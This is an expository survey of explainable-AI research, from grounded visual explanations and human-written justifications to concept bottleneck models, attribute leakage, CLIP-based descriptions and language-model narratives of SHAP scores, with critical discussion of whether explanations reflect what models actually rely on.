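*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents a full version of their remedy, which checks sentences against the picture before showing one. The original network writes 100 candidate sentences. A simple grammatical rule extracts phrases such as "red beak" and "black face" from each. Another network, trained on many everyday photographs with labelled regions, then finds the part of the image that best fits each phrase and scores the match.

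These scores are hard to compare. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score lower than one for "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The researchers therefore trained one more network, the phrase-critic, to turn all the phrases, regions and scores for a sentence into a single number. Its training examples were pairs of human captions and altered copies, in which "red head" might become "black head". The loss for each pair was

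max(0, score of altered caption − score of real caption + 1)

so the penalty disappeared once the real caption scored at least one point higher. Altered copies worked better than captions borrowed from other photographs, which were often so different that the critic learned little from them, or so similar that they were also true.

The system discards candidates that are too improbable as sentences and picks the highest-scoring one left. Without the first step, it could choose a sentence that mentions a long neck twice, since both mentions match the picture.

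Crowdworkers checked the results on 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62% of the sentences that the critic chose, compared with 52% of those chosen for fluency alone and 50% of those chosen by the raw matching scores. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 60%, 51% and 48%.) The share of individual phrases that were correct hardly changed, from 77% to 78%. In one error, the system described a bird with a black beak as having a red one because it was holding a red fruit.

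The system can also use the critic to answer "why not?" questions, the form that Miller found everyday questions usually take. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the system takes phrases from its explanation of the most similar cormorant photograph, finds the one that fits the auklet worst, and negates it to say that the bird "does not have a long flat bill". This resembles Biran and McKeown's missing evidence, but it comes from comparing pictures. Nobody tested whether the classifier would have predicted "cormorant" if the bill had been long and flat.

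### Asking people for reasons

Caption writers describe what they see, and a description often omits what matters for a particular question. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, therefore asked people to write reasons. According to an earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2017), annotators answering for questions about pictures saw an image, a question and its answer, and wrote a clause to follow "because". For pictures of activities, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", using at least ten words and without naming the activity.

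For example, the caption for one street scene says that a gang of biker police is riding in formation, whereas an annotator who was asked why these people can arrest someone wrote that they are Vancouver police.

Park and colleagues collected 41,817 reasons for answers to questions and 54,090 for activities. They avoided questions like "What color is the banana?", which need little explanation, and favoured questions that earlier annotators thought a child under nine could not answer. They also included pairs of similar pictures with different answers to the same question, so that a network could not succeed by memorising one reason per question.

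Their system first answers a question about an image. It then uses the image, question and answer to select regions of the image, and writes a reason based mainly on those regions. For "Is this a healthy meal?" it might answer no, point to a hot dog, and mention the hot dog and its toppings in its reason. The network learned where to point from human-written reasons. Annotators had also outlined the relevant evidence in 12,000 cases, but the researchers used those outlines only for testing.

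Judges compared the network's reasons with human ones for 1,000 correctly answered questions and 1,000 correctly identified activities. They rated the network's reason at least as good as the human one for 45% of the questions and 38% of the activities. When Park and colleagues trained the same network on ordinary captions, the figures fell to 35% and 23%. The 2016 bird method, retrained on captions of the activity pictures, reached 17% for activities.

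A model can learn to give reasons without its answers getting worse. For questions about pictures, one option was to train the answering network first and then freeze it. This kept its answers exactly as they were, but it also meant that the reasons could not influence them.

### Predicting a reason along with the label

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, train a model to predict a reason as well as a label. Each training case has inputs, a label and an explanation from someone who knows the field. The simplest version of the method combines the label and explanation into a single category. A lender might have categories such as "refuse because of too much debt" and "refuse because of unstable income", which any standard classifier can learn. The program can only return explanations that people have supplied, so it never uses a term its readers don't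 know.

Annotators have to give a reason for every training case. Codella and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts often took no longer to give a label and a reason than to give a label alone. The researchers had no suitable collection of reasons, so their own experiments used existing ratings and do not test this. For photographs rated for beauty, the "explanation" was 11 ratings of related attributes. For 476 molecules rated for pleasantness, it was 19 ratings of qualities such as "musky" and "burnt".

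The effect on accuracy varied with the method. The table shows how often each method put a case in the correct third of the scale. The last two methods arrange the training cases so that similar ones lie close together, then average the nearest neighbours of a new case. Each figure is the best result over the settings tried.

| Method | Photographs | Smells |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label only | 41.4% | 52.2% |
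| Predict label and explanation together | 47.3% | 44.9% |
| Neighbours with similar labels | 51.1% | 60.9% |
| Neighbours with similar labels and explanations | 52.6% | 65.2% |

Most of the improvement came from using neighbours, which needs no explanations. Adding explanations gained 1.5 points for photographs and 4.3 points for smells. The gain for smells is only three of the 69 test molecules, and that version had a larger average error than the simple method when predicting the exact pleasantness rating. Predicting labels and explanations together made the smell results worse and, when the explanations were weighted poorly, lowered accuracy on photographs to 32%. These results give little reason to expect explanations to improve a model, though they need not harm it.

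*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to payment fraud. Its network, JOEL, first predicts concepts that fraud analysts use, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history", then computes its decision from the layer that predicts them. An analyst reviewing a payment sees the concepts and the decision, and can correct either.

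Training such a network takes far more labelled payments than analysts could produce. The retailer already had a system of hand-written rules, so the researchers made about 300 links between its rules and the concepts. For example, if a customer had tried several cards in a week, the payment received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". This let them label 9.3 million payments automatically. Three analysts labelled another 1,561 by hand.

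The chosen version caught 22.8% of frauds while wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate payments. The best version that predicted the concepts and the decision side by side caught 20.0%. Both versions learned the concepts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a network trained on fraud alone would have caught more.

JOEL reproduced the labels derived from the rules much better than it reproduced the analysts' labels. Balayan and colleagues measured how often JOEL scored a payment with a given concept higher for that concept than a payment without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. The average over 12 concepts was 84% for the automatic labels and 54% for the analysts' labels. After further training on 1,000 payments labelled by the analysts, the average for the analysts' labels rose to 61%, but four concepts got worse. All three concepts that describe legitimate payments stayed below 50%,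 so an analyst would have had no good reason to trust JOEL's grounds for accepting a payment. The analysts' labels may also have been inconsistent, since their own fraud decisions were right only 60% to 64% of the time.

### Reasons that come from people, not from the classifier

All these systems learn from what people say supports a label, not from how the classifier chose that label, and the researchers acknowledge this. Codella and colleagues say their method imitates a person's reasoning without examining the model's. Park and colleagues compare theirs to one person explaining another's actions.

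Justifications learned from the bird captions can hide what a classifier relies on. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), which still uses these captions to train image models, notes that they mention neither the species nor the background. Suppose a classifier recognised western grebes mainly by the water around them. A network trained on the captions would still write about the red eye. The sentence would be true, and the phrase-critic would accept it because the eye is in the picture. Readers would not know that the classifier might fail on a grebe on land.

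There is some evidence that the reasons a system gives differ from what its predictions are based on. In the system that Park and colleagues built, the answering network and the explanation each give more weight to some regions of the picture than to others. For activities, the answering network's regions had almost no correlation with the evidence that people outlined (0.01), while the explanation's regions had a correlation of 0.39. The explanation therefore pointed to what people would consider relevant, often in different regions from those the answering network weighted most. The weights are only a rough guide to what a network used, but the gap is large.

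Another of their tests shows that the reasons agree with the predicted answers, but it cannot show that the reasons describe what led to those answers. People guessed whether the network had answered correctly, and the explanation raised their accuracy from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities and from 57.5% to 70% for questions. However, they could see the correct answer, and the network had generated its reason to fit its own answer. If the correct answer is "painting" and the reason mentions pushing a vacuum cleaner, the network evidently answered "vacuuming". The test also differs from most practical uses, because people who already know the correct answer rarely need the prediction.

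A justification doesn't have to describe the model. A bird-watcher who reads "red eye" can check it against the photograph and a field guide, but this does little to show whether the classifier can be trusted on the next thousand photographs, which no one will check. Readers may also take the word "because" to mean that the sentence gives the classifier's own reason. "This bird has a red eye, as western grebes do" would be a weaker claim and just as useful to the bird-watcher.

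### Vision-language models

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. A current vision-language model can answer a question about an image and then explain its answer if the user asks why, or it can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers no longer have to collect a set of reasons for each new task, but they still have to check whether the explanations are good.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, score explanations on two qualities that closely match the two aims of the bird network. For "visual fidelity", a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For "contrastiveness", the program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation and estimates how strongly the rest supports each one:

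contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers

In one example, a model predicts that an afternoon photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows from a sun at its peak. The shadows are not in the photograph, so fidelity is only 0.5. The explanation omits the time on the clock, so it supports "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", and its contrastiveness is 0.57.

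He and colleagues designed the scores for people who cannot see the image, such as blind users. In one of their experiments, showing participants the product of the two scores made them 11.1 percentage points better at judging whether an answer was correct. But the scores concern the image and the answer, so an explanation could score perfectly on both and still leave out what the model relied on.

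In some tasks, such as judging how persuasive an image is, several explanations may be equally reasonable, so there is no single correct one to compare a model's explanation with. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) studies models on this task. It checks whether an explanation agrees with the model's decision and fits the image, and how sensitive the decision is to the explanation.

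A more direct test is to change the picture. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) do this in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They use an image editor to alter a feature that the model's explanation cites, then ask the question again. For example, if the explanation cites a yellow traffic light, they turn the light green. The model passes if its new answer fits the change and its new explanation acknowledges it. On 120 questions, average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 is perfect. The scores depend on which language model extracts the features and judges the replies. With a different one, Gemini's score fell to 0.56.

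*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also tests whether explanations omit evidence that affected the answer. In about 5,300 cases, each pairing a picture with a question or a statement, the researchers removed one object from the picture and measured how much this changed the probabilities that eight open models gave to the possible answers. Faithful explanations would mention an object more often when removing it changed the probabilities more. The table shows the average correlation between the size of this change and whether the explanation mentioned the object, where 0 means no relationship.

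| | Answer first, then explain | Reason first, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need general knowledge | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Whether a statement fits a picture | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Explanations written after an answer were a better guide to it than reasoning written before it, for all eight models on both sets of pictures, though the relationship was weak in both cases. The models sometimes mentioned an object that had made little difference and left out one whose removal changed the probabilities a great deal. A manual check found that about 12% of the test's edits or their descriptions were wrong.

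## Making predictions depend on attributes that have names

A network trained on captions can justify the label "western grebe" by citing the bird's red eye even if the classifier relied on the surrounding water. One way to prevent this is to build the classifier so that its prediction has to depend on the red eye. A concept bottleneck model converts an image into scores for a list of named attributes, called concepts, and computes its prediction from those scores alone.

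### How a concept bottleneck works

The idea is older than deep learning, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to apply it to almost any neural network. The model has two stages:

prediction = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is a network that scores each attribute, and f computes the label from the scores. The scores are a bottleneck because they are f's only input.

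Suppose a small model chooses between two birds using three attributes, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

western grebe = 2 × red eye + 1 × long neck

Laysan albatross = 2 × hooked beak

In one photograph of a grebe, the eye is in shadow, so g gives "red eye" a low score. The albatross then gets the higher total, and the prediction is wrong. A bird-watcher who reads the scores can find the mistake, change "red eye" to 1, and let f recompute the totals.

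| | Red eye | Long neck | Hooked beak | Grebe total | Albatross total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from g | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A report that the corrected prediction depended mainly on the red eye score is faithful, because anyone can check it by redoing the sum. But g is still a deep network, and the sum doesn't show how g computed 0.1.

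Koh and colleagues tested the design on the collection of bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues had used, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, that radiologists consider when they grade arthritis. They trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished g. Joint training adjusts both stages together to minimise

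label error + λ × attribute error

where λ sets how much the attributes count.

| Training | Birds: correct species | Knees: typical error in a grade from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no attributes | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, perhaps because doctors use these same findings to assign the grade. On the birds, joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it did so by adjusting g's attribute scores to help identify the species.

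The researchers also tested whether attributes make a model less dependent on backgrounds. They pasted photographs of each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model identified 51.8% of the birds and the ordinary network 37.3%. Many species share attributes such as "black wings", so g's training photographs showed them against many backgrounds. The joint model still did far worse than it had on the original photographs.

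### Correcting the attributes

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. One joint model, trained with too little weight on the attributes, made slightly larger errors after correction. Koh and colleagues assumed that the expert never makes a mistake.

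A successful correction, like an attribution score, is not evidence that an attribute causes the outcome. Correcting a swelling score may improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 participants to judge whether emails were fraudulent and, in another study, asked 342 to decide which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The models used six attributes, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and classified about eight of every ten items correctly.

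For the emails, people without help were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's label were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw the attributes were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the groups with help were not statistically significant overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw attributes they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

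People who could change attributes mostly changed the ones the model had got wrong. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that attributes improve decisions only if people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the attributes, and try changing them. The last condition is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to change anything, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

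### Attribute lists from a language model

Training a bottleneck of this kind requires people to label attributes in thousands of images. From 2022, researchers avoided much of that work by using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the phrase fits the image. It can therefore score how well any phrase fits a photograph without further training.

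Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 for useful features for recognising each category in a photo. For a hen, these might include a beak and feathers. The score for a category is the average match over its phrases:

score(category) = (1 / number of phrases) × Σ match(phrase, image)

One version of CLIP identified 71.6% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, from the category names alone. With the descriptions, it identified 75.0%. The gain on the 200 bird species was much smaller, from 63.1% to 63.5%.

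Editing a phrase changes every later prediction, not just the one that correcting a score would change. GPT-3 mostly described the groom at a wedding as wearing a tuxedo, and the classifier often failed to recognise weddings from other cultures. Menon and Vondrick added descriptions of clothing such as a dashiki or a kimono, and accuracy on those weddings rose considerably. GPT-3 made other mistakes because it wrote its descriptions without access to the images. It described jackfruit by its taste and smell, and it described the Vespa scooter as a wasp, which is what "vespa" means in Italian.

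Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a full bottleneck this way, called LaBo. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each category, and another model split them into short phrases. The researchers removed the category names and selected 50 phrases per category, favouring phrases that fit few categories and differed from one another. LaBo then learns a weight for each pairing of category and phrase:

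score(category) = Σ weight(category, phrase) × match(phrase, image)

With all the training images, LaBo identified 71.8% of the birds, compared with 75.5% for a linear model trained directly on CLIP's numbers. Over 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the linear model 87.4%. With only one training image per category, LaBo led 63.4% to 51.7%, so GPT-3's knowledge evidently helped when examples were scarce.

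The phrases worked less well as explanations. Annotators judged that, on average, a phrase fit only 14% of the ten images that CLIP matched most strongly with it, though some images were too small to judge well. One of the three most heavily weighted phrases for the arctic tern was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which no photograph of a tern shows. CLIP's score for that phrase may still help to identify terns, but it can't be measuring what the phrase describes.

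### Random words

If predictions depend on what the descriptions mean, replacing the descriptions with nonsense should lower accuracy. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called WaffleCLIP. Menon and Vondrick would match an image with "waffle, which has a round shape", but WaffleCLIP replaces the description with random words such as "foot loud" or strings such as "jmhj, !J#m".

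| Text matched with the image | Average accuracy over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Category name | 57.3% |
| Name and GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% |
| Name and descriptions of a different category | 55.0% |
| Name and random words or characters | 58.6% |
| Name, random text and a broad type such as "food" | 59.5% |
| All of these, with GPT-3's own descriptions | 60.2% |

The category name stayed in every phrase and accounted for most of the accuracy. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to averaging, because many variations on "waffle" give a steadier estimate than one. Accuracy fell when they scored each category by its best-matching description instead of the average. That scoring should have worked well if particular descriptions were informative.

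The words mattered, since descriptions of the wrong category made results worse and naming a broad type improved them. Meaning also mattered when the name was unfamiliar. CLIP was trained before the game Wordle became popular. When Menon and Vondrick searched for pictures of it by name, none appeared in the top ten results, but all of them did when they used GPT-3's descriptions. However, they tested only two new categories, with very few images.

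LaBo removes category names from its phrases, so the names cannot explain its accuracy. Yet Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* that random words could also work in this kind of bottleneck. With 512 phrases, a model using random words identified birds as accurately as one using GPT-3's attributes, but with 64 phrases the random-word model's accuracy dropped sharply.

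The version of CLIP they used describes an image with 512 numbers, and each phrase's match score measures the image along one direction in that 512-dimensional space. If 512 phrases point in sufficiently different directions, their scores contain all the information in the original numbers, just as distances to enough landmarks determine a person's position on a map, whatever the landmarks are called. The linear layer can then use information that has nothing to do with the words.

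To address this, Yan and colleagues shortened the list of phrases. They trained a small set of directions to separate the species, then chose the GPT-3 phrase closest to each direction. Accuracy was 60.3% with 32 phrases for all 200 species, compared with 65.2% with 312 phrases. A reader can check 32 phrases much more easily than LaBo's 10,000. The results show that the choice of phrases matters, but they don't show that each score measures what its phrase describes.

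### Scores that contain more than their names

Random words are an extreme case of leakage, in which an attribute's score contains information that its name doesn't mention. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more an attribute's predicted value reveals about the label than the attribute's true value does. Leakage also occurs with sensible attributes that people have labelled.

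In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that attribute scores can carry information beyond what the attributes' names describe. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score the remaining digits on two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the attributes should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But a second network given only the two scores told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

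The scores were informative because they were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the two might get different scores even though neither is a 4. This happened even though the first network was trained without any information about odd and even numbers, so training the stages separately does not prevent leakage.

In another test, the label depended on three unrelated facts, but the model had attributes for only two. An ordinary network given the true values of those two attributes ranked a positive case above a negative one 87.5% of the time. The bottleneck model did so 99.9% of the time, so its two scores must have contained information about the third fact. Adding an unlabelled score to hold the missing fact did not keep that information out of the other two.

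Leakage makes the weights misleading too. If a model's "increased tremor" score strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor might conclude that tremor was a strong sign of the disease in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that the score could be predictive for some other reason.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The attributes people recorded for the bird photographs are not enough to identify every bird's species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on the attributes annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. Bottleneck models, which have to estimate the attributes from the image, identify more than 70%. Each photograph had only one annotator, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large.

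The training labels partly explain this. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes found in most photographs of that species. If most crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a picture that shows only its head. These labels differ from the annotators' original ones in about 18% of cases. A network can match them best by recognising the species from any clue and then reporting its typical attributes, much as Hendricks and colleagues' definitions gave every downy woodpecker a red spot.

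Saralajew and colleagues tested this by restricting each attribute score to a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information about species in the original scores had come from a wider view. Even with the restriction, the model often scored attributes of the body, wings and tail from the bird's head. For body attributes, the strongest patch was near the body in only 18% of cases. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised this to 46% but lowered species accuracy to 25%.

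They also examined the concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes the second stage a list of extra numbers for each attribute. It identified 76.9% of the birds, while a linear classifier given only its visible attribute scores identified 69.7%. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that an attribute described, the attribute's score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, though a reader watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

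### Corrections that make a prediction worse

If a score contains hidden information, replacing it with the right answer can delete information the second stage was using. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued that this leakage is harmless if the model's extra numbers contain what the named attributes miss and if information about each named attribute stays in its own score.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions are not enough. A model can come arbitrarily close to meeting them, and correcting its attributes can still increase its error by any amount. The extra numbers stay fixed during a correction, but the second stage has learned to use them alongside the model's own mistaken scores. For example, the extra numbers might compensate for the network's tendency to miss red eyes in poor light.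 If a bird-watcher then corrects the eye score, the model counts the red eyes twice and may predict some other red-eyed species.

One existing remedy for harmful corrections trains the model to predict well once someone has corrected every attribute. But a doctor facing hundreds of attributes will correct only a few, and Verghese and colleagues found that the training did not reliably prevent harmful corrections in that situation. They added a penalty for any intermediate correction that increases the error. Together, the two methods made such increases much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy, but did not eliminate them.

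### Other remedies

The most direct remedy is to round every attribute to yes or no before computing the label. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy on two-way tasks with deliberately uninformative attributes to about 50%, as expected from chance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that leakage is impossible by definition if a model learns its attributes separately and rounds them.

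Other results show that this is not guaranteed in practice. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no attributes can reveal a lot about an image. Saralajew and colleagues add that when every bird of a species has the same labels, the pattern of yeses and noes alone can identify the species. Rounding also removes real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for an eye in shadow.

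Low measured leakage doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* compares four kinds of model, one of which had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from the attributes.

A newer approach gets the attributes from a network that already does the task well. In March 2026, MIT News described one such method in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*. The underlying paper is *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The method has four steps:

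1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal numbers so that only a few units are active at once, extracts candidate attributes.
2. GPT-4.1 names each candidate after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the attribute is present in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new bottleneck learns to predict these marks, and a linear layer computes the label from them.

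De Santis and colleagues then limit the linear layer so that, on average, five attributes account for at least 95% of a category's score. The table compares the methods at this setting. The original networks are small by current standards.

| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues' method | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
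| Best rival bottleneck | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

In one example, the model wrongly predicted a common skin cancer, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the right diagnosis. A dermatologist could have looked for the nests, found none and made the same correction.

The researchers repeated the random-words test on the birds. With three to five attributes per prediction, real attributes did better than random words, but with ten or more they did about equally well. Even with few attributes, random words did much better than chance, so limiting the number of attributes reduces leakage but doesn't stop it. A rival method labelled attributes only on images of the species they were meant for. With random words, it nearly matched the original network using one or two attributes per prediction, because an attribute that is positive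 for only one species is practically the species label.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a related method that combines attributes discovered inside a network with ones that people choose in advance.

### What can be named

A bottleneck gives its reader more control than a sentence written after the prediction. The bird-watcher can change the red eye score and see how this affects the prediction, whereas editing the sentence "because it has a red eye" would not affect the classifier. But a score can still measure something other than the attribute it is named after, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its attributes as intended.

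Unlike a post hoc explanation, a bottleneck restricts the classifier to attributes that have names. Yang and colleagues report that this restriction lowered the accuracy of an earlier model, which took its attributes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The model correctly classified 56.0% of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. When its developers added a direct path from the image to the label, the model could also use information missing from its explanations, and accuracy rose to 69.9%, almost the same as for a model with no attributes.

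The drawbacks of making predictions depend on named attributes vary by subject. A bottleneck would add little to a loan model, because its inputs already have names. Arthritis grades depend on findings that radiologists named long ago. In other fields, a network may have learned something useful that nobody has named yet, but people can sometimes learn it too. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

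## Language models that put attribution scores into prose

Since 2023, researchers have passed a predictive model's attribution scores to large language models and asked for a narrative, a short connected text that presents the scores as reasons for the prediction. Unlike Biran and McKeown's program, a language model needs no templates, and it can use its general knowledge to explain each score. These explanations make the text easier to follow, but they may be unrelated to how the predictive model works.

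### From scores to a narrative

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, set out a typical procedure:

1. A trained model makes a prediction about someone, and SHAP gives each feature a score.
2. A program ranks the features by the size of their scores, whether positive or negative, and keeps the top three.
3. The program writes a prompt that describes the data and explains what SHAP scores mean. For every feature, the prompt gives a description, the person's value, and the average among people who got the favourable outcome.
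4. The prompt ends with the top three features, their scores, and instructions on what to explain and in what style.
5. The language model writes the narrative.

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use four features and the average over all the training data, and they tell the language model to suggest why each feature could have had its effect. With these settings, the narrative for the loan applicant might read as follows. The words in italics come from the language model's general knowledge, and the rest comes from the prompt.

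> The model predicts that you will default on this loan. The main reason is your five recent credit inquiries, compared with an average of 1.5, *since people who are short of money often apply to several lenders*. You have also been in your job for only one year, compared with an average of six, *and a new job is easier to lose*. Your debt-to-income ratio of 0.6 is twice the average, *which leaves you little room for an unexpected bill*. Your eight months of savings count in your favour, *because you could keep paying for a while without an income*, but they do not outweigh the other factors.

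The applicant can now see that the score for her job depends on a comparison with other people, and why inquiries might count against her. But the words in italics don't correspond to anything in the loan model, which subtracts 0.2 for every year in a job and contains no information about how easily people lose their jobs. The narrative also leaves out her clean payment record, which has only the fifth-largest score.

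### How people responded to the first narratives

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach, which they called XAIstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why a model could have made its prediction. The story had to end with a summary and be at most eight sentences long.

In one survey, 66 people without data science training read narratives about two predictions and said whether each narrative was a convincing interpretation. They answered yes 93.2% of the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as showing that people preferred narratives to the original explanations, which were SHAP scores. However, the respondents never saw the scores, so they could not compare the two. The paper's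 own experiment found that narratives made people follow an AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The 36 data scientists in another survey did see the scores. They found the narratives convincing 77.8% of the time, and most said they would use them to explain predictions to a general audience. Only 38.9% felt the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding. Five objected that the narratives contained assumptions that might be wrong.

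A survey suggests that a story can convince people even when it is based on little information about the model. In one example, an image classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed the label. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a missile launch. Across six such images, 82 respondents rated GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 had no information about which part of the picture mattered.

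Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered four questions using narratives and four using SHAP charts. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last question had no correct answer, so its figures show agreement with the model.

| Question | Narrative | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
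| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you lend to this person? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The largest one is hard to interpret because every narrative ended with a summary, which made it easier to pick the right summary from a list. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some questions may have been harder than others. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even someone who reads SHAP scores correctly cannot reliably use them to answer questions like the second one.

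None of this shows that the narratives were accurate. In one example from Martens and colleagues, the applicant's record lists him as renting, but the narrative describes him as living in his own house. The researchers printed GPT-4's first response instead of choosing the best of several, so such errors may have been common.

### Grading narratives automatically

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that adds a check on the generated text. Its Narrator uses GPT-4o to turn SHAP scores into text in the style of a few sample narratives that the user writes. Its Grader then uses GPT-4o to score the text on accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a word count to score conciseness. If the grade is too low, the system can show the user an ordinary chart instead.

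Zytek and colleagues found that the Grader agreed with human labels 96% of the time on 50 narratives labeled for accuracy, and equally often on another 50 labeled for completeness. They then used it to see how sample narratives affected the Narrator. Without samples, the narratives earned perfect grades for accuracy and completeness but were long and in the wrong style. With five handwritten samples, the fluency grade rose from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4, while accuracy fell from 4.0 to 3.1. The best overall grades came from using one handwritten sample and three generated ones that the Grader had approved.

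Some of the low accuracy grades were the Grader's mistakes. In the two best settings, every narrative about one set of malware files got zero for accuracy, probably because they used phrases such as "larger file size" and the Grader had no averages to check them against. The Grader also rejected a narrative that correctly reported that a mushroom's lack of smell had raised its predicted risk of being poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was cautious about a dangerous subject.

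### A list in sentences or a story with causes

Some generated explanations are just lists of scores with a sentence for each item. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call these "descriptions". In their example, a model predicts that a 22-year-old is a good credit risk. The description gives each feature's rank, value and score in nearly identical sentences. Only the narrative version mentions that the positive score for the size of the loan counts against the applicant, and it presents the applicant's age as the strongest counterweight.

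Cedro and Martens identify four properties of a narrative: continuous structure, causes and effects, fluency, and varied vocabulary. They propose seven measures of these, most of which use perplexity, a number for how unpredictable a language model finds a text. Perplexity alone is misleading, because it favours the repetitive description (4.65) over the narrative (15.10). One of the new measures instead shuffles the sentences and calculates

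continuous structure = (perplexity after shuffling − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Shuffling should disrupt a story more than a list. The narrative scores 0.52 and the description 0.40.

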